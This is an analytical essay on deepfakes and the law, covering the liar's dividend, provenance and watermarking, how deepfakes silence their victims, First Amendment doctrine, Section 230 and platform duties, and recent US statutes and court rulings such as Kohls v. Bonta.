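French president Emmanuel Macron's comments in October 2026 are harder to classify. Four days after riots in France, he accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images of the riots. The newsletter article *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that he did not say which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, so this is not a proven denial of genuine footage. But nobody can check his accusation without knowing which images he meant, and it invites doubt about all images of the riots.

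A denial may also be useful when it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who claims that someone cloned his voice in a recording of an unlawful order. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim can delay the trial and force the prosecution into an expensive dispute between experts. Surveys of public support would not measure this benefit.

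### Ways to restore trust

The most direct technical answer is to let honest people prove their recordings are genuine. A provenance record attaches information to a file, such as its publisher and where it was recorded, with a cryptographic signature that a forger cannot reproduce. Editing software can log later changes in the record, and viewers can click an icon to see the file's history.

At *We Hold These Truths*, a 2023 event at the Washington think tank CSIS, Mounir Ibrahim of the provenance company Truepic said this mattered to him because of what he had seen as a US diplomat working on Syria. People risked their lives to film the war, but officials at the UN Security Council and elsewhere dismissed the footage as fake. Truepic had since helped build an app that Ukrainians could use to document war damage to cultural sites.

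A provenance record shows where a file came from, but it doesn't prove that what the file depicts is true. Andy Parsons of Adobe illustrated this at the same event with a photograph from the Bosnian war. The photographer had smuggled it out in the 1990s and later scanned it on a device that supported provenance records. The signature could authenticate the scan, but people still had to trust the photographer about the picture.

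Adoption is the other difficulty. Chesney and Citron warned that such systems would have limited use until one became common enough for the main platforms to require it. By 2023, Adobe's provenance coalition had about 1,000 members, including camera makers, and Photoshop could attach provenance records. The size of the coalition is weak evidence of how many ordinary recordings carry these records.

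Some newer measures label AI content instead. Vlachakis notes that the European Union's AI Act has required such labels since August 2026. In October, Lead Stories used an OpenAI tool to find a hidden watermark that identified a viral video as AI-generated (*FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub*, 2026). A watermark helps to expose a fake, but its absence does not prove that a recording is genuine, because the forger may have used a tool that adds none.

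Wide adoption would also hurt people whose recordings have no signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that signing would remove the liar's dividend for signed recordings and raise it for the rest. Suppose there are 900 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, all unsigned, so each has a 10% chance of being fake. If 800 of the genuine ones gain signatures, 100 genuine recordings and 100 fakes remain unsigned, and the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises to 50%. Parsons said that people should be sceptical of content without provenance, but that would include old footage, as well as video from anyone who has a cheap phone or good reason not to identify themselves. The Syrians whom Ibrahim described could easily have been among them.

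Constant self-recording, the "life log" that Chesney and Citron predicted and feared, would do too little about false denials to justify its harms. It could give an innocent person an alibi against a fake, but a guilty person who denies a genuine recording will keep his log private. A court could use the log to expose him only if it could force him to hand it over, and then everyone who kept a log would be storing evidence against themselves. The logs would also record friends and strangers who had never agreed to it.

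Silbey and Hartzog (2019), in *The Upside of Deep Fakes*, propose repairing institutions instead of authenticating files. They argue that education, journalism and representative democracy already had deep problems, and that fixing these might also take away much of the power of deepfakes. This fits Habgood-Coote's view that trust depends on social practices, and it would help people whose recordings have no signature. But repair is slow, and Silbey and Hartzog call their wider hope for it a "hunch". It is also unclear how much repair is needed, because the fact-check in Schiff and colleagues' second experiment cancelled the liar's small gain even though only about a third of the control group said they trusted the media.

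## Free expression as a reason for and against regulating deepfakes

Free expression is usually an argument against regulating deepfakes, because a law broad enough to stop the harmful ones may also punish satire, art and political criticism. It can also be an argument for regulation, because a deepfake can frighten the person it shows into silence, and a law that prevents this protects speech.

In the opening paragraphs of the foreword, Chesney and Citron mention free expression only as one of the symposium's subjects. They set out the case against a broad ban in *Deep Fakes*, and Citron's 2019 testimony to Congress contains her clearest argument that deepfakes silence their victims.

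### How deepfakes silence people

Citron told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had reported on political corruption. People using false names circulated a deepfake sex video of her, and some posts added her address, her phone number and the words "I am available". She received death and rape threats and could not write for weeks. In 2019 Ayyub told Citron that she feared being photographed in public because someone might use the picture to make more deepfakes. Citron said that other targets of such videos also go offline, even when this may hurt their careers.

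Franks and Waldman argue that if anyone's photographs can be turned into material for blackmail or harassment, even people who have not been targeted may censor themselves.

Ayyub's case is good evidence that a deepfake can stop someone from speaking, even if nobody believes the video. But Citron gave no estimate of how many people have withdrawn from public life, and evidence of self-censorship by people who were never targeted is harder to find. A law might not have helped Ayyub much, since her attackers hid their identities. It might have done more for Noelle Martin, an Australian whose face appeared in fake pornography when she was at school. The police told her nothing could be done.

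The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an American in Ayyub's position could not claim that her private attackers had violated her constitutional rights. But the argument that deepfakes can silence their victims still gives legislators a reason to act, and courts can weigh that silencing against the speech that a law restricts.

### What the First Amendment protects

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is the leading case on lies. Xavier Alvarez falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against such claims. The Supreme Court struck the law down, but no opinion had a majority. The plurality would let the government punish lies intended to cause a kind of harm that the law has traditionally recognised. The concurring justices would also accept other laws against harmful lies, as long as they did not restrict free speech disproportionately.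 The dissenters would give no protection to lies that do harm and serve no legitimate purpose.

All nine justices accepted that the government can act against the harm that some lies do, but most denied that it can punish a statement merely for being false. One reason, which the Court gave in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), is that people who fear punishment for mistakes will also hold back true statements. This is why a public official who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. A private person may have to prove only carelessness.

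Chesney and Citron conclude that the government can still punish deepfakes used to defraud, threaten, blackmail or defame private people, and deepfakes likely to incite immediate violence. They also think laws against impersonating officials would survive. A lie about who is speaking makes it harder for listeners to judge what they hear, so it does little for public debate.

Chesney and Citron reject a general ban, partly because it would cover harmless edits, such as those that make a recording clearer. They also consider a narrower ban that would require proof of serious harm and intent to deceive. They object that intent is often unclear, so a prosecutor who disliked a video's politics could treat a parody as a deception. People might then stop making parodies of politicians, even if prosecutions were rare.

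This objection applies to some extent to the remedies they prefer, since a court in a fraud case also has to decide what someone meant. But courts have had a long time to define fraud and defamation, and "serious harm" in a new statute would have no such history.

However, the older remedies do little about harm to society as a whole, as noted in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. A fake that misleads the public about a war or an epidemic may defame nobody, even if it does more damage to shared facts than a defamatory one.

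Deepfakes are especially difficult to regulate in elections. Courts had repeatedly struck down laws against campaign lies before deepfakes existed, and the Supreme Court has held that the fear that voters will choose badly is not a compelling reason to limit speech. Chesney and Citron doubted that deepfakes would change this.

### Control over one's own likeness

Legislators could extend the right of publicity beyond commercial uses of a person's likeness. Chesney and Citron found the existing right of little use because most people who make abusive deepfakes don't earn money from them. The broader right would help more victims, but politicians could also use it against their critics.

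Thomas Kadri instead wants to curb the right to control one's likeness. The title of his Maryland Law Review essay, *Drawing Trump Naked*, suggests the danger that a president with full control over his likeness could sue an artist over an unflattering portrait. An obvious joke is usually safe under defamation law, which requires a false statement. The right Kadri wants to curb has no such requirement, so labelling the picture as satire would not necessarily protect the artist.

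Kadri's position can be reconciled with protecting victims. Chesney and Citron see the right of publicity as useful against deepfakes mainly in cases of false endorsement, which a narrower right could still cover. Someone in a fake sex video would need a different law whether or not the right was narrowed.

### Deepfakes as forged evidence

Chesney and Citron treat deepfakes as a kind of lie and ask how much harm they do. The law professor Marc Blitz (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* that a deceptive deepfake is more like forged evidence.

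Suppose Alvarez had backed up his boast with a deepfake of President Reagan giving him the medal. Someone who hears the boast knows it comes from Alvarez and can decide whether to trust him, whereas someone who sees the video thinks they are checking the facts for themselves. Blitz compares the video to a fake government register of medal winners, which he believes every justice in *Alvarez* would have allowed Congress to ban. In his view, people have a right to put falsehoods into their own words and art, but not to falsify the sources that others use to check them.

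Artists would keep their free-speech protection. For example, the government could not have ordered the removal of the scene in *Forrest Gump* where President Johnson awards the Medal of Honor to a fictional character. For videos that mix expression with apparent evidence, Blitz proposes intermediate scrutiny, under which the government needs a significant interest and must not favour one viewpoint. He expects that rules requiring people to disclose their deepfakes would often pass this test.

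A test based on harm and Blitz's theory can lead to opposite results. The Reagan video might not harm anyone in particular, so the harm test could protect it, but Blitz's would not. A clearly labeled sexual deepfake deceives nobody, so Blitz's theory offers little reason to punish it, although the person it shows may suffer badly.

Blitz's theory suits the problem of truth decay better, because it protects the reliability of recordings without needing an individual victim. It depends, though, on people trusting video. If viewers come to doubt every clip as much as they doubt a stranger's word, a deepfake becomes no different from any other lie. Blitz replies that courts should preserve the old boundary, as they have done when new technology threatened to give the police too much surveillance power. But courts can't make viewers trust video again, and they would still have to decide which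 clips viewers had reasonably taken as evidence.

### Making platforms take reasonable steps

Platforms are easier to find than anonymous creators, but Section 230 prevents people from suing a platform as the publisher of what its users post, or for removing offensive material in good faith. Congress passed the law in 1996, after a court held the online service Prodigy liable for defamatory comments because it had tried and failed to filter profanity. Chesney and Citron agree that this immunity helped the internet grow, but they object that courts have extended it even to sites that solicited illegal content.

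Chesney and Citron would require platforms to take "reasonable steps" in return for immunity from liability as publishers, and those steps would vary between platforms. They accept that a large social network can't respond to every complaint within a day or two, but it may be able to detect copies of material already found to be unlawful. Platforms would have to do more as detection improved. The proposal would not make any new kind of deepfake illegal.

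Chesney and Citron themselves raise the main objection, that platforms would delete lawful speech to avoid liability. Suppose a post earns a platform $1, and leaving up an illegal post costs it $10,000 in damages. The platform gains by deleting any post with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being illegal, which would include a lot of satire. Capping damages at $1,000 would only raise that threshold to 1 in 1,000.

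A platform that took reasonable steps would not face this calculation, because it would keep its immunity even when it made a mistake. But this would reassure a platform only if it could predict what a court would consider reasonable, and Chesney and Citron admit that the limits would be hard to define. Besides the expiry date, damages caps and notice rule described earlier, they suggest a federal law against suits meant to silence protected speech and a requirement to collect data on what platforms remove. Congress could use the data to spot excessive deletion, but only after it had happened. The notice rule could make the problem worse, since anyone who disliked a video could send a complaint, and the platform would then have to delete the video or risk a lawsuit.

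### Franks and Waldman against the civil libertarians

Franks and Waldman think this worry about restricting speech gets too much weight. They attack three beliefs that they attribute to civil libertarians: that truth wins in an open marketplace of ideas, that counterspeech is the best answer to harmful speech, and that even modest restrictions end up silencing minorities.

On the marketplace of ideas, Chesney and Citron argue that deliberate deception doesn't help anyone find the truth, and that falsehoods often drown out true speech. They cite the illusory truth effect, in which people become more likely to believe a false claim the more often they see it. Their claim that corrections "often backfire" goes too far. In the deepfake experiments discussed earlier, corrections worked only partly, but none of them strengthened belief in the fake.

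A civil libertarian could accept that truth often loses to falsehood and still oppose regulation, arguing that officials would be worse judges of truth than the public. Chesney and Citron take this concern seriously, and quote the legal scholar James Weinstein's warning against letting officials decide which factual claims are true in ideological disputes. Franks and Waldman show that the marketplace of ideas works badly, but not that officials would do better.

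Chesney and Citron's argument about counterspeech is much stronger for sexual deepfakes. They compare these to publishing someone's home address or real nude photographs, which nobody can answer with a better idea. A woman can prove that a video is fake and still suffer the humiliation and threats. The argument doesn't extend to most political deepfakes. A candidate can deny a fake speech, release the original and get journalists to report the forgery. These responses may come too late or fail to reach everyone, but they at least address the harm.

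Franks and Waldman concede that governments have often used speech laws to silence dissidents and gay people. But they argue that bad laws in the past don't make a good one impossible, just as the misuse of criminal law against women is no reason to legalise rape. They add that powerful groups also silence weaker ones when there is no regulation. In one survey they cite, lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more than seven times as likely as heterosexual people to have been threatened with the release of intimate images. Of 396 posts counted on a "revenge porn" website, 378 showed women.

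These figures mostly concern real images, but they support the claim that doing nothing also harms people. The comparison with rape is less convincing, because officials enforcing rape law do not have to judge the content of political speech. Officials have fairly little to interpret in a law against publishing sexual images of someone without consent. They have far more discretion under a law against "deceptive" election videos, so the civil libertarian fear of abuse is much more plausible there.

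### What legislatures and courts have done

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. For fakes of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to, and the crime does not cover matters of public concern. The criminal provisions applied at once. Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours and had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for doing so.

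This law is narrower than Chesney and Citron's proposal because it imposes a specific duty without making all of a platform's Section 230 immunity conditional. Platforms may still delete too much, since a platform with 48 hours to act has little reason to investigate a doubtful complaint.

Laws on political deepfakes have done badly in court. In September 2024, California passed AB 2839, which Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* describes as a ban on knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content with malice. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who received the material could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer.

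Christopher Kohls sued on the day California's governor signed the law. He had made a video that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make the presidential candidate call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him, he had labelled the video as parody, but the disclaimer that the law required was too big to fit on it. The governor had publicly denounced the video before signing the law, which gives some support to the fear that officials will use such laws against their critics.

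Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) and ruled against it permanently in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to serve it. He noted that the law punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not those that might help one. It also covered more than defamation, because the harm only had to be "reasonably likely", and more than fraud, because nobody had to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury.

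The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute adds that Mendez criticised California for choosing censorship over counterspeech and fact-checking, and said a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

AB 2839's definition was close to what Blitz had in mind, since it covered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. But Blitz would also require a law to be viewpoint-neutral, and Mendez found that this one was not, so his ruling leaves open whether a neutral law against forged recordings could be upheld.

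A companion law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove reported deepfakes of candidates near elections. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, which overrides state law, so states cannot impose this kind of requirement unless Congress amends the statute.

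California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes the challengers' March 2026 brief as a defence of the ruling on AB 2655. The institute's case page listed no decision as of August 2026. The injunction stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people and companies that sued.

The case has divided groups that work on digital rights. EPIC, a privacy group whose board Citron chaired from 2017 to 2019, supported California in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). FIRE and TechFreedom, two free-speech groups, backed the challengers on appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

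Requiring a label may violate the First Amendment, though it once looked safer than a ban. Chesney and Citron noted that the Supreme Court had upheld rules making campaigns disclose who was behind their messages. But MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 a federal judge found that a Montana disclaimer law probably violates the First Amendment. The law covers AI-generated political advertisements within 60 days of an election if they aim to damage a candidate or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters. The judge blocked enforcement only against the former state legislator and political action committee that had sued, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

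Matthew Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among state laws. The California and Montana rulings all come from trial courts, and higher courts may disagree. The fact that Congress passed a law is also weaker evidence that it is constitutional than a court ruling would be. Even so, laws on intimate and political deepfakes have clearly fared differently, much as Chesney and Citron's reading of *Alvarez* would predict.

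The difference makes sense because whether someone consented to a sexual image is a narrower question than whether a video might unfairly cost a politician votes, and because counterspeech can help the politician more. The hardest cases will be both sexual and political, such as a realistic nude image of a president made as satire. A court might well protect the image as comment on a matter of public concern, but a platform that receives a complaint would probably delete it before a court could rule.
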